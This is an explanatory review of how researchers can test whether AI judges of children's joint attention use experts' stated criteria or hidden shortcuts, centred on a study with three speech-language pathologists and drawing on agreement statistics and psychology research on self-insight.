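# Whether AI judgements of social behaviour follow experts' stated criteria or hidden heuristics, and how to test it

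## Expert criteria, cues and hidden heuristics

Behavioural coding turns a recording of people interacting into scores. A trained coder watches the video and marks how often or how clearly the behaviours described in a manual occur. The work is slow. Coders using the Brief Observation of Social Communication Change (BOSCC), an autism measure, score 20 items from a 12-minute play session. Researchers have therefore begun to give the manual to a large language model instead. *Towards Automated Clinical Behavioral Coding with Large Language Models* (Prescott, Kommineni and colleagues, 2026) does this for two of the BOSCC items. Other researchers use a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images or video and sometimes sound.

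A model that gives the same scores as the experts may have reached them in a different way. A cue is any observable feature of behaviour that can inform a judgement, such as where a child looks. Stated criteria are the cues that experts name in a manual, a scoring guide (rubric) or an interview, along with the importance they say each cue has. A hidden heuristic is a rule that drives a judge's verdicts but is missing from the stated criteria and usually from the reasons the judge gives. Both models and people, including experts, can have hidden heuristics.

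### Joint attention as the example

Joint attention means that a child and another person knowingly share attention to the same thing. *Developmental Trajectories of Joint Attention and Behavioral Request in Infancy* describes a typical scene in which a mother sets a string toy going and her baby watches it, smiling, and looks back and forth between the toy and her face. The looking back and forth matters because two people can look at one toy without noticing each other, which Terrace, Bigelow and Beebe (2022), in *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, call parallel looking. For the attention to be joint, each must also acknowledge the sharing, by a look, a smile or a sound. A child may respond to someone else's gaze or gesture, or may start the episode by directing the other person's attention. The review *Joint attention in autism* treats these as separate skills.

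Anyone who writes a coding manual for joint attention has to choose what counts as an episode. Nilsson Gerholm, Kallioinen and von Rosen (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories and Sequential Analysis of Triadic Joint Attention*, followed 14 Swedish children from nine months to three years. They counted an episode only if one partner started it around an object or event, both kept their focus there for at least three seconds, and there was an overt sign of sharing, such as a gaze shift, a gesture or a word. The coders in *Joint attention and exogenous attention allocation during mother-infant interaction at 12 months* looked for a narrower sequence in which the infant turns to the source of a sound, then to the mother, then back to the source, with the looks within two seconds of each other. Both rules are reasonable, but they would not always pick out the same moments.

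Three kinds of cue recur below: gaze (where the child looks), action (pointing, reaching, walking off) and vocalisation (anything from babbling to sentences). *Towards Aligning Multimodal LLMs with Human Experts* (Shi and Choo, 2026) drew them from speech-language pathologists' explanations.

### How a model comes to give a verdict

A language model acting as a judge typically receives the case, the criteria and some scoring instructions, according to *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026). Prescott and colleagues, for example, used the BOSCC, in which each item has a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. They gave the model one question at a time, along with definitions, exclusions, coding guidance, the two permitted answers and the evidence from a six-minute segment, which in most runs was a transcript. The model returned an answer and its written reasons (its rationale), and the researchers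 traced the answers through the flowchart to a score.

Video is harder to supply than a transcript because only some models accept it directly. For those that do not, *PsycheMME* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 questions about filmed social situations, sampled one still frame per second, up to 64. Another option is for a person or a second model to describe what happened, so that the judge sees only text. Shi and Choo had one model describe each five-second segment under gaze, action and vocalisation, and a second model read the descriptions and label the child's joint attention Strong, Moderate or Poor. Their design separates observation (what people did) from judgement (what it amounts to). Text is the usual input in this field. *The Social Gaze of LLMs* (Liu, Rabbani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 176 publications on such systems and found that the language model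 itself received text in 171 of them. Only 22% of the publications dealt with facial and gaze cues.

These conversions can remove the behaviour the rubric is used to assess. Terrace and colleagues note that small movements between infants and mothers, including shifts of gaze and head, often last only 250 milliseconds. At one frame per second, a glance that short has about a one in four chance of appearing in a frame. If 64 frames are spread evenly over a ten-minute session, the chance falls below 3%. Sampling at one frame per second will capture a three-second stare at a toy, but will usually miss the quick look at the mother's face that makes the attention joint. Joint attention and parallel looking can therefore produce the same frames.

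### Four separate questions

Whether a model "follows the rubric" comes apart into four questions, and a model can do well on one and badly on the next.

Cue availability is whether a judge can detect and report a cue when asked about it directly. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models with questions of this type about short clips of young children. The best model scored 62% on shared attention, compared with 93% for people, although the best models were about as good as people at identifying the child's age or the setting. On questions about what happened at a given moment, median accuracy was about 44% for actions shorter than a second and about 60% for those lasting five seconds or more. The only commercial models tested were two small ones, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, so larger models may score higher.

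*Does the cue change the verdict?* A model may report a glance correctly and then ignore it. Cue influence is how much the verdict changes when the cue changes and everything else stays the same, so measuring it requires altering the input. Hu and colleagues ran a crude version of this test by removing the recording. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 64% from the questions alone and 77% with the full video and speech transcript. Some of the 64% is lucky guessing, but most of the score did not require anything that anyone did on screen. The rubric's wording could also hint at the score, and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) investigates whether it does so independently of the answer being evaluated.

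A judge can detect and respond to every cue in a rubric and still combine them by a different rule. The Swedish coding rule requires every criterion to be met, so without an overt sign of sharing there is no joint attention, however long the two look at the toy. A judge that adds up points could let ten seconds of common focus make up for the missing sign. To check for this, researchers can estimate the weight a judge gives each cue from many of its verdicts, then compare these estimates, called a captured policy, with the weights the judge reports.

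Prescott and colleagues found that the model applied some criteria too strictly and others too liberally. In one session the examiner asked a child which door to open, the child answered "number one", and the examiner asked where number one was. The model did not count the follow-up as part of the same exchange, because it required a closer link between the questions than the criteria specify. On a question about unusual speech it was far too liberal, answering yes for 21 of the 28 segments where the human coder had answered no. Some of these errors came from the transcript. For example, the speech recogniser had turned "A cookie!" into "I'm cookie", which the model treated as odd self-reference.

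Hu and colleagues scored models' rationales separately from their answers. On questions about when to step into an interaction, 283 of the models' 569 correct answers came with rationales that had weak support from the annotated cues or contradicted them. For other correct multiple-choice answers, the share was under 8%. Another language model graded the rationales, but psychology experts who checked a sample endorsed 90% of its assessments. The quality of a rationale does not prove whether a hidden heuristic produced the answer. Even when a model cites the right cues, its verdict may have relied on others.

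### Measuring agreement

The usual test compares labels and doesn't address any of the four questions. Liu and colleagues found that about half of the publications they reviewed used only benchmarks and standard machine-learning metrics to evaluate their systems. The most common metric was accuracy, the share of cases in which the judge's label matches the reference label.

Accuracy overstates a judge's skill when one label dominates. *Do Clinician-Scored Examples Help LLMs Code ADOS-2 from Hour-Long Transcripts?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 48 children assessed with the ADOS-2, a standard autism observation. Clinicians gave 36 of them a score of 0 on the item for stereotyped language, so a judge that gave every child a 0 without reading the transcripts would be right 75% of the time on that item.

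Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the agreement that two judges reach, $p_o$, with the agreement they would reach by luck, $p_e$, if each kept the same proportions of labels but handed them out at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

For the judge that always answers 0, $p_o$ is 0.75. The agreement expected by chance is also 0.75, because three quarters of the clinicians' scores are 0. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0, whereas perfect agreement gives 1. For ordered scores, weighted kappa penalises a two-point miss more than a one-point miss. Before statistical recalibration, the main scoring methods that Lin and colleagues tried reached a weighted kappa between 0.22 and 0.30 with the clinicians, averaged over eight items.

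Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when judges disagree systematically. It suits a panel of experts because it can handle three or more judges and missing labels, and its ordinal form counts a disagreement between Strong and Poor as larger than one between Strong and Moderate.

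### Why agreement cannot identify the rule

In a hypothetical example, an expert and a model rate 100 clips of a child playing beside a parent. The expert looks only at the child's eyes and rates a clip positive if they turn to the parent. The model uses only the direction of the child's head. Children usually turn their head and eyes together, so the two point the same way in 90 of the clips.

| Where the child turns | Clips | Expert (eyes only) | Model (head only) |
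|---|---|---|---|
| Head and eyes to the parent | 45 | positive | positive |
| Head and eyes elsewhere | 45 | negative | negative |
| Eyes to the parent, head elsewhere | 5 | positive | negative |
| Head to the parent, eyes elsewhere | 5 | negative | positive |

The expert and the model agree on 90 of the 100 clips. Each rates half the clips positive, so they would be expected to agree on 50 by chance, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. Most researchers would be pleased with that, but the model is wrong on all ten clips where the cues conflict.

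Another model might go by the eyes but misread them in one clip out of ten, at random. It would also agree with the expert on about 90 clips, with a kappa of about 0.80, but it would get about nine of the ten conflicting clips right. The overall score therefore can't be used to distinguish the two models. Collecting more clips of the same mixture would not help, since both models would still be at 90% with 10,000 clips. Only clips where head and eyes disagree show which rule a model uses. Ordinary footage has few of these, so experiments on gaze deliberately make the head and eyes point in different directions.

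The difference between the two models starts to matter when the footage changes. Suppose a clinic films children in high chairs, where they move their eyes more than their heads, and the head and eye cues disagree in 40 out of 100 clips. If half the clips are still positive on each cue, the head-only model's kappa falls to 0.20, while the error-prone eye-based model's kappa stays the same.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the general form of this argument in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind but dropped to guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned the corners. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels all fitted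 the original pictures, so no test on similar pictures could show which one the network had learned. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it succeeds on familiar data but fails on different data. They also give an example of a shortcut in animals, in which rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze were smelling the paint.

Lin and colleagues may have found something similar in their pilot work with video. The features their system learned from short segments could be used to identify which recording a segment came from with 79–85% accuracy. The researchers took this as a sign that comparisons between children mostly reflected who was in the room and where, and to a lesser extent what the child did.

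### Harmless shortcuts, biased ones, and cues the rubric left out

Finding that a model uses a cue experts did not list leaves open whether anyone should object. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, read 287 papers to see what researchers mean when they call a correlation spurious. Only 12 relied on the statistical meaning, that the link is not causal. The rest called a correlation spurious because the cue is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a human would not use it, or it does harm. In judgements of social behaviour, a cue can be open to one of these objections but not the others.

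Head direction is a harmless shortcut as long as heads and eyes move together and the exceptions don't disadvantage any group of children. This depends on the footage as well as the model, so it may not hold in another clinic. Head direction is also sometimes a stated criterion rather than a hidden heuristic. In the study of infants, mothers and sounds, coders measuring how long an infant attended to the mother accepted the direction of the face, the gaze or both.

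A model may take a biased shortcut based on who the people are. Huynh and colleagues asked models whether one person had responded to another's action. The models detected 54–57% of the real responses between an adult and a child, but only 39–40% of those between two adults or two children. The researchers suspect that the models use coarse demographic cues to infer each person's role. A model that does this would undercount responses between two siblings at play, and a test set made up mostly of parents with children would barely reveal the bias.

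When a model departs from a rubric, the rubric is sometimes at fault. Nilsson Gerholm and colleagues point out that many definitions of joint attention cover only gaze and vocalisation, although touch often starts an episode, especially between deaf or hard-of-hearing children and their caregivers. A model that took account of touch would be right to depart from a rubric based on such a definition, and the rubric should be amended.

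Other cues are hard to classify as either criteria or heuristics. In the Swedish recordings, close proximity and a neutral mood were among the strongest predictors of joint attention, although the three-part coding rule mentions neither. A model that relied on closeness would often agree with the coders. Closeness may well help two people share a toy, but a child can also sit in a parent's lap and ignore the parent. Testing whether a model relies on closeness would require clips of that kind.

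## A test case: speech-language pathologists and joint attention

Speech-language pathologists assess and treat children who have trouble communicating, and joint attention is one of the things they look for. Shi and Choo had three of them judge it in 25 YouTube videos, then tried to get models to do the same. The study, accepted at the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, is small, but it scores observation and judgement separately and shows how much the experts disagreed about the same few seconds of video.

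### How the pathologists marked the videos

Each pathologist worked alone for about two hours. In a 10-minute interview, she explained what joint attention meant to her, what made it strong, moderate or poor, and which behaviours she looked for. She then had 80 minutes to go through all the videos, marking the start and end of each stretch where the child's joint attention seemed strong or poor and adding a short reason. In a final 20-minute interview, she reviewed her decisions and the cues behind them.

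Shi and Choo cut the videos into 638 five-second segments and gave each segment the label of the mark that overlapped it. Any segment a pathologist had left unmarked became Moderate. The segments add up to about 53 minutes, so a pathologist had little time to watch anything twice while also marking and writing. A Moderate label could mean that she judged the child's attention to be moderate or that she didn't rate the segment at all. The labels don't show which, and she wrote reasons only for Strong and Poor.

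The footage also covers a narrow range of interactions and children. Judging by their titles, 16 of the 25 videos demonstrate Parent–Child Interaction Therapy, in which therapists coach parents during play, and three of those show habits to avoid, such as giving commands. Most of the rest show psychology tasks or therapy sessions. In 16 videos the child is between four and six, old enough to share a game just by talking about it. Shi and Choo acknowledge that the children are probably neurotypical and that this left few Poor segments. One of the pathologists told them that detecting poor joint attention is often the more important task in a clinic.

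### The same cues, weighed differently

The pathologists all used gaze, action and vocalisation, but they weighted these cues differently. In one segment a child sits on the floor with a toy aeroplane and says, "I want to go to the Bahamas. Fly there now," without looking at the parent. One pathologist, SLP2, rated this Poor because the child made no visual contact. Another, SLP3, rated it Strong because she saw the child's words and handling of the plane as a clear attempt to communicate. SLP1's label was Moderate. Shi and Choo think she was giving credit for the imaginative speech, but she may not have marked the segment.

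| | SLP1 | SLP2 | SLP3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she said makes joint attention strong | back-and-forth referencing, shared interest | gaze shifts, alternating eye contact | emotional reciprocity, coordinated interaction |
| Child talks about flying the plane, no look at parent | Moderate | Poor | Strong |
| Child looks back and forth between a toy and the parent's hands, reaches, says nothing | Moderate | Strong | Poor |
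| Child points at a toy lion, says nothing | Moderate | Strong | Poor |
| All segments: Strong / Moderate / Poor | 155 / 472 / 11 | 195 / 392 / 51 | 150 / 437 / 51 |

SLP3's ratings go from higher than SLP2's to lower when the child goes quiet and uses eyes and hands. A difference in leniency alone wouldn't reverse the order, so the two must be weighing the cues differently or using different ones. The lion comes from a video of a therapy session about learning animals, where a child who points at a lion may be doing as told. SLP3 did find the gesture mechanical, and she may have been going by what happened before the segment began.

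The stated weights don't always predict the verdict either. SLP2 named alternating eye contact as the sign of strong joint attention. Yet *Human–AI Alignment of Multimodal Large Language Models with Speech-Language Pathologists* (Shi and Choo, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes a segment that all three rated Strong although the child's eyes stayed on a toy. The parent had told the child to listen, and the child said they wanted to build. Perhaps SLP2 was looking for a response to the parent, which children often give with their eyes but can also give in words. The child with the plane may not have been answering anyone. If so, SLP2 was using a hidden heuristic, but one segment is far too little evidence to establish that.

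Across all 638 segments, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.19. SLP1 and SLP2 agreed best, at 0.31. SLP3 agreed less with each of them, at 0.15 with SLP1 and 0.11 with SLP2. Some of this disagreement may come from how they marked the timeline rather than what they valued. In the precursor to this study, *Towards Multimodal Large-Language Models for Parent-Child Interaction* (Shi, Le and Choo, 2025), two pathologists marked 26 videos. One pathologist's marks lasted 5.6 seconds on average and the other's 14.5. On a five-second grid, differences like this produce disagreements even when both people have noticed the same event. The two marked about nine and seventeen minutes of film, and gave the same label to only about four minutes.

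To score the model, Shi and Choo gave each segment the label that at least two of the three pathologists chose. That produced 136 Strong segments, 469 Moderate and 10 Poor. They dropped the other 23 segments, including all three in the table above, because each label had received one vote. The model's score therefore leaves out the segments on which the experts were most divided.

### Describing what happened

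In the first stage, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote six short entries for each segment, three about the parent and three about the child, such as "The child reached towards the puzzle pieces." Two members of the research team checked every entry against the video and nearly always agreed (kappa 0.92). On average across videos, the model was right on 88% of actions, 87% of vocalisations and 86% of gaze. All three were right in 81% of segments. That figure would be nearer 65% if the errors were independent, so the errors seem to cluster in the same segments. In the worst videos, only half the entries for gaze or vocalisation were right.

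These results are much better than those of the earlier study, in which Shi and colleagues asked models to find the strong and poor moments in a whole video. GPT-4o, which received still frames and a transcript, mentioned eye contact in only 24% of its accurate descriptions and was right about it 63% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash mentioned it in 92% but was right only 44% of the time, because it tended to report that parent and child were looking at each other whether or not they were. The moments the models picked overlapped with the experts' for only about 2% of the time that either had marked. Shi and Choo credit their improvement to the structured prompt, but they also used a newer model and much shorter clips, so it is hard to say how much the prompt contributed.

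The checkers were probably generous, because they had the model's sentence in front of them when they looked at the video, which makes a plausible sentence easy to accept. A sentence like "The child looked at the blocks" also names a correct target even if it leaves out the quick glance at the parent that made the attention joint.

Some gaze errors were more obvious. In the toy plane video, Gemini repeatedly described the child as looking at the parent when the child was looking at the plane. If it made this error in the Bahamas segment, a judge relying on the description would have been wrong about the cue that made SLP2 choose Poor.

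### Rating the descriptions

Before the second stage, the checkers corrected the wrong entries (fewer than 15%), changing as little as possible. GPT-4.1 then read the corrected descriptions of a whole video at once and labelled every segment. The results therefore measure how well it judges from descriptions that people have already corrected. Shi and Choo describe them as a likely upper bound on the system's performance without human help.

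In one condition the model received only a definition of joint attention and an instruction to act as a speech-language pathologist. In the other it also received the labelled segments from all the other videos as examples. Shi and Choo averaged three runs at a slightly random setting, which they chose because it scored best on these same segments. With the examples, accuracy rose from 0.45 to 0.64 and kappa from 0.10 to 0.26.

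A judge that answered "Moderate" every time, without reading anything, would be right on 469 of the 615 segments, or 76%. That beats the model in both conditions. Such a judge would have a kappa of 0, though, and would never find a Strong or Poor segment. The accuracy figures alone hide what the model was doing, but the precision and recall that Shi and Choo report for each label make it possible to work out roughly how often it used each one:

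| Label | Segments in the answer key | Model's uses, no examples (correct) | Model's uses, with examples (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 136 | 180 (64) | 200 (87) |
| Moderate | 469 | 260 (206) | 360 (305) |
| Poor | 10 | 175 (7) | 50 (2) |

With examples, the model found 87 of the 136 Strong segments. Assigning 200 Strong labels at random would have found about 45, so the model did get something useful from the descriptions. But much of its improvement came from using the labels in more realistic proportions. Without examples, it called more than a quarter of the segments Poor. Correcting that raises accuracy even if the model gets no better at telling segments apart. The agreement expected by chance rose from about 39% to 52%, which accounts for roughly two thirds of the 19-point gain.

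The model looks worst on Poor. It used the label about 50 times but found only two of the ten segments marked Poor in the answer key. However, SLP2 and SLP3 each labelled 51 segments Poor, and another pathologist agreed with each of them on at most ten. Scored against this answer key, either of them would also look bad at spotting poor joint attention.

The model's kappa of 0.26 is in the same range as the pathologists' agreement with each other. The comparison favours the model, because it was scored against a majority view that excluded the 23 most disputed segments. Alpha and kappa also treat near misses differently, so the numbers are only loosely comparable.

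It is not obvious how the model could have done much better from the text it had. Shi and Choo print three of the labelled examples:

- **Strong:** a silent child looks down at a board game and moves a piece, while the parent says "I like this."
- **Moderate:** a silent child places a piece on the board, looking at the board and the pieces.
- **Poor:** the parent asks if the child is getting the trains ready, and the child says "Train" while looking down at the track.

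None of these children looks at the parent, and the only one who speaks is in the Poor example. Either the labels are noisy or the pathologists were responding to something the descriptions leave out. Facial expression and tone of voice are obvious candidates. None of the six entries covers either, although SLP1 took emotion into account and SLP3's whole definition depended on it.

### Whether observation really aligns better than judgement

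Shi and Choo conclude that the model aligns with experts more reliably when observing than when judging. Asia Research News summarised this for the public in *AI can observe child behaviour*, which says that AI can reliably identify the cues but people still have to interpret them. In *More Than 1v1*, a follow-up that included five families, Shi and Choo (2026) report that pathologists found the layout of cues familiar but did not regard it as clinical judgement.

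The conclusion is plausible, but the numbers don't establish it. The 81% and the 64% come from different models and different scoring methods, and the observation score measures agreement with the research team, not with the pathologists. The pathologists agreed that gaze, action and vocalisation matter, but those three headings cover nearly everything a child can be seen or heard to do. They never independently recorded where the child was looking in a given segment. SLP2 and SLP3 may have disagreed partly because they sometimes saw different things.

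A simple test would be to have each pathologist describe the same set of segments before rating any of them, noting where the child looked, what the child did and what the child said. If their descriptions matched closely but their ratings still diverged, that would support the claim. A newer model might well describe gaze better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but that would not show how much the experts agree about gaze.

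### Figures that differ between versions

The models look better at judging in the 2025 version, where Shi and Choo reported an average precision of over 75%, than in the 2026 version, where the plain average over the three labels is 0.44. The earlier figure comes from two smaller models, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini, and from comparisons with each pathologist separately. High precision on Moderate is easy to get, because a judge that always gives that answer has a precision of 74% against SLP1. The 2026 version also gives two different figures for average accuracy, 57% in its list of contributions and 64% in its results section.

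The data also have some oddities. The earlier version has 26 videos and the later one 25, yet every label count is the same. The accuracies for gaze, action and vocalisation also match to four decimal places, although the two versions describe different ways of calculating them. Shi and Choo said in 2025 that they had preferred unscripted play to demonstrations, but in 2026 they describe most of the videos as demonstrations, which fits the titles. They also seem to have mixed up SLP1 and SLP2 in two places in the earlier version, and they corrected this in the later one.

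Only the 2025 version reports that GPT-4o mini, which answered directly, did better than o4-mini, which wrote out its observations and reasoning first. Shi and Choo took this as a sign that experts judge joint attention by quick pattern recognition rather than explicit reasoning. That may be true, but the result is weak evidence for it, because the comparison changed both the model and the answer format, and neither difference is much evidence about how people think.

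### What the study leaves untested

Shi and Choo never removed or altered a cue to see whether the rating changed, and they did not estimate how much weight GPT-4.1 gave to each cue, so their study can't show which cues affected the model's ratings. It also can't show whether the model follows the experts' stated criteria, because the model never received them. The definition in the prompt covers actions, vocalisations and gaze, and counts looking at a shared object as well as looking at a person. It doesn't explain what separates Strong from Poor, or how any of the three pathologists weighed the cues. The model had to infer that from the examples or use its own rule.

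The model could easily have picked up the wrong rule. In the 2025 version, the models received one example for each label. The child looks at the toys in all three examples but speaks only in the Strong one. The simplest rule that fits is that a talking child has strong joint attention and gaze doesn't matter. A model using that rule would agree with SLP3 about the plane and ignore the cue SLP2 cared about most. It is unknown whether GPT-4o mini did anything like this.

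The study's own data could answer some of these questions, and Shi and Choo said they would release the annotated set. Each segment has six descriptive entries, a rating from GPT-4.1 and a label from each pathologist. Researchers could turn the entries into simple facts, such as whether the child looked at the parent, whether the child spoke and whether the parent gave praise, then compare which facts predict the model's ratings and which predict each pathologist's labels (a later section explains this method). The entries about the parent deserve particular attention because the pathologists' task was to rate the child. If the model gives higher ratings when the parent sounds more enthusiastic but the child's behaviour is the same, it is partly rating the parent.

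The most useful segments would be those where the cues conflict because the child talks without looking at the parent or looks without talking. GPT-4.1's weighting resembles SLP3's if it rates the children who talk higher, and SLP2's if it rates the children who look higher. The 23 segments missing from the answer key belong in this analysis because each has one expert vote for Strong and one for Poor.

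The checkers' corrections could support something closer to an experiment. They often changed a single detail, such as whether a child was looking at the parent or down at the table. With 3,828 entries and an error rate somewhat under 15%, there could be several hundred pairs of descriptions that differ in one cue. Running GPT-4.1 on both versions, with the rest of the video unchanged, would show how often that cue alone changes the rating. This would require new model runs but no new footage or expert time.

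Even so, the 638 segments provide far less evidence than 638 independent cases would, since segments from one video share the same child, parent and game. Many of the videos also belong to one therapy series, so a pattern in the model's ratings might not hold for other families. No analysis of the six entries can recover how much weight SLP3 gave to a smile or a tone of voice, because nobody wrote those down.

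## Whether experts use the criteria they state

All three pathologists could name the cues they looked for, but Shi and Choo did not test whether those cues explained the labels. Psychologists have tested whether human judges use the cues they name since the 1950s. Their results matter for any model given an expert rubric, because if the experts didn't follow the rubric themselves, a model that followed it perfectly would still disagree with them.

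### Recovering a judge's weights

The usual starting point is the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, which *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) applies to the decisions of a court and a bank. A person judging behaviour can't directly see what she wants to know, such as whether a child is sharing attention, so she infers it from cues. A cue's ecological validity is how well it indicates the thing in question, and this may differ considerably from the weight it has in her verdicts. Her achievement is how closely her verdicts match the truth.

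Policy capturing estimates the weights. The judge rates many cases, all described by the same cues, and a regression finds the formula that best reproduces her verdicts:

$$J = b_0 + b_1C_1 + b_2C_2 + \dots + b_kC_k + e$$

$J$ is the verdict, for example a rating from 1 to 5. Each $C$ is the value of one cue in the case being judged, such as how many times the child looked at the parent, and $k$ is the number of cues. Each weight $b$ is the change in the predicted verdict when its cue goes up by one unit and the other cues stay the same. $b_0$ is the prediction when every cue is zero, and $e$ is the error, the actual verdict minus the predicted one. The regression finds the weights that give the smallest sum of squared errors. The fit, $R$, is the correlation between the predicted and actual verdicts.

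The next step is to compare these weights with the ones the judge reports. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, asked judges to divide 100 points among the cues according to importance. To get comparable numbers from the regression, he calculated a relative weight for each cue:

$$w_i = \frac{\beta_i r_i}{R^2}$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the regression weight of cue $i$ after rescaling the cues and verdicts to the same spread, and $r_i$ is the correlation between that cue and the verdicts. The relative weights add up to 1, so a weight of 0.3 corresponds to 30 points.

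Relative weights can mislead when cues are correlated. Suppose an expert counts a child's looks at the parent but deducts for those the parent prompted. Children look more when parents prompt more, so the two effects can cancel out and leave no correlation between prompts and verdicts. Prompts would then get a relative weight of zero, and the expert would seem to ignore them although she considers them in every verdict. Hoffman uses a textbook example with this pattern, in which the regression weights are 0.80 and −0.57 but the relative weights are 1 and 0. Hoffman saw the zero as an advantage, because a regression can also give a large weight to a cue that the judge never saw. Researchers can avoid the problem by constructing cases in which the cues vary independently.

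### Why a good fit does not reveal the rule

A formula that adds up cues can fit the verdicts of a judge who doesn't add them up. For example, 100 hypothetical clips might vary in two cues, a shared focus on a toy and an overt sign of sharing. Both cues are present in 45 clips, neither is present in another 45, and each appears alone in five. One judge requires both cues for a positive verdict, while another accepts either. The regression gives both judges weights of 0.5 per cue and an $R$ of 0.95. Only the intercept, $b_0$, differs, by 0.1. Yet the judges disagree on all ten clips that contain a single cue.

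Hoffman gave a purer case, in which $X + Y$ and $\sqrt{X^2 + Y^2 + 2XY}$ produce the same verdicts whenever the sum is positive, so no set of such verdicts could show which calculation a judge performed. His word "paramorphic" comes from mineralogy, where calcite and aragonite share a chemical formula but differ in crystal structure. Like the formula, a captured policy is correct at one level, but it does not show how the judge reached the verdict.

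Even when a formula fits a judge's verdicts well, its weights can be uncertain. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* presents evidence that formulas that weight every cue equally predict numerical outcomes better than clinicians' intuition does. If so, a formula with somewhat wrong weights may also predict a judge's verdicts well.

### How well people know their own weights

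Hoffman reported on two judges who estimated the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues about each person, then rated everyone again several days later. A formula modelling how each judge weighted the cues produced predictions that correlated 0.95 with Judge 15's ratings, which is as high as that judge's own consistency allowed. The correlation for Judge 18 was 0.83, and about 18% of the consistent variation remained unexplained. But Judge 18 reported the weights more accurately. The weights Judge 15 reported differed noticeably from the formula's, most of all on three of the nine cues. A judge can evidently be predictable without accurately describing how they judge, though two people are too few to show how often this happens.

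Psychologist D, a counselling psychologist, described a much more elaborate method for judging sociability from eight personality scales. He looked for patterns, paid little attention to middling scores and considered some scales only in pairs. Hoffman built a formula with these features, and its predictions correlated 0.88 with D's ratings, while a plain weighted sum of the original scores reached 0.91. D had also overstated the importance of the paired scales. Hoffman suspected that people like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but admitted that he was arguing from a sample of one. A weighted sum can fit the ratings of a judge who uses a complex method, as the two-cue example shows, so D may have used patterns, although the ones he described didn't help to predict his ratings.

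Slovic and Lichtenstein's 1971 review became the standard reference for serious discrepancies between the weights people report giving to cues and the weights inferred from their judgements. Many later studies found much closer agreement. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites that review and Reilly and Doherty's 1992 work for a more moderate view, that people have some insight into their own policies and that how much they seem to have depends on how researchers measure it. Experts could also report their weights accurately but still weight cues poorly. According to Weller and Barkett, Karelaia and Hogarth's 2008 meta-analysis confirms that judges systematically give cues the wrong weight for predicting the truth.

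Nisbett and Wilson (1977) make the best-known case against self-insight in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

Another of their experiments is closer to judging social behaviour. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was warm in one version and cold in the other, but his appearance and accent were the same. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group believed that these features had made them dislike him, but in fact their dislike had made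 the features irritating. An expert who has decided that a child is engaged might likewise see the child's glances as more meaningful, then cite them as her reason.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their judgements by guessing which influences are plausible, and are right when the plausible influence is the real one. In a study by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a job application in which five details varied, including the applicant's grades and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They then rated her and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Their reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects for ratings of intelligence, but −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility. People who saw only a summary of the details made almost the same guesses as those who had read the application.

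These correlations appear to rest on only five details each, so the low ones are very imprecise. Critics who reanalysed the data found signs that the readers did have some insight. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes (1981)* argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively and that participants may have responded as they thought the experiments required. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggested that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

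Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders is still useful for testing experts. They proposed counting a correct report as self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. For the pathologists, this would mean checking whether SLP2's stated weights predict her labels better than a colleague's guess at those weights does. If they don't, her explanation may only reflect common professional knowledge about joint attention, though that knowledge might still make a good rubric.

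### When the mismatch comes from the measurement

Chen and colleagues show how a researcher can mistake a measurement problem for a lack of insight. They used data on 1,396 people who said how much they cared about seven qualities of AI answers, such as creativity and safety, and then rated answers from 21 models. Participants compared up to four answers to the same prompt, and the analysis included 29,347 ratings.

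Length, which the survey had not asked about, had the strongest association with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, after allowing for the other measured features and for which model wrote it. The researchers also measured each surveyed quality from the text, for instance by counting cautionary phrases for safety. People who said they cared more about a quality gave only 0.09 points more credit for its measured level, on average (95% interval −0.08 to 0.25).

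When Chen and colleagues measured the qualities by how other participants had perceived each model, the extra credit rose to 0.93 points. People who cared about safety did favour models that others found safe. Phrase counts had made this look like poor self-insight because they were a bad measure of what people meant by safety. Part of the improvement could come from averaging over many raters, and these were crowdworkers rating late-2023 models, so the result may not carry over to trained clinicians. Still, a pathologist who says she values emotional reciprocity could also appear to lack self-insight if a researcher checks her ratings against seconds of eye contact.

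Specific requests were more informative about people's judgements than general priorities were. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less credit for length afterwards. Asking a pathologist what would change her mind about a particular clip may therefore reveal more about her criteria than asking what she values in general.

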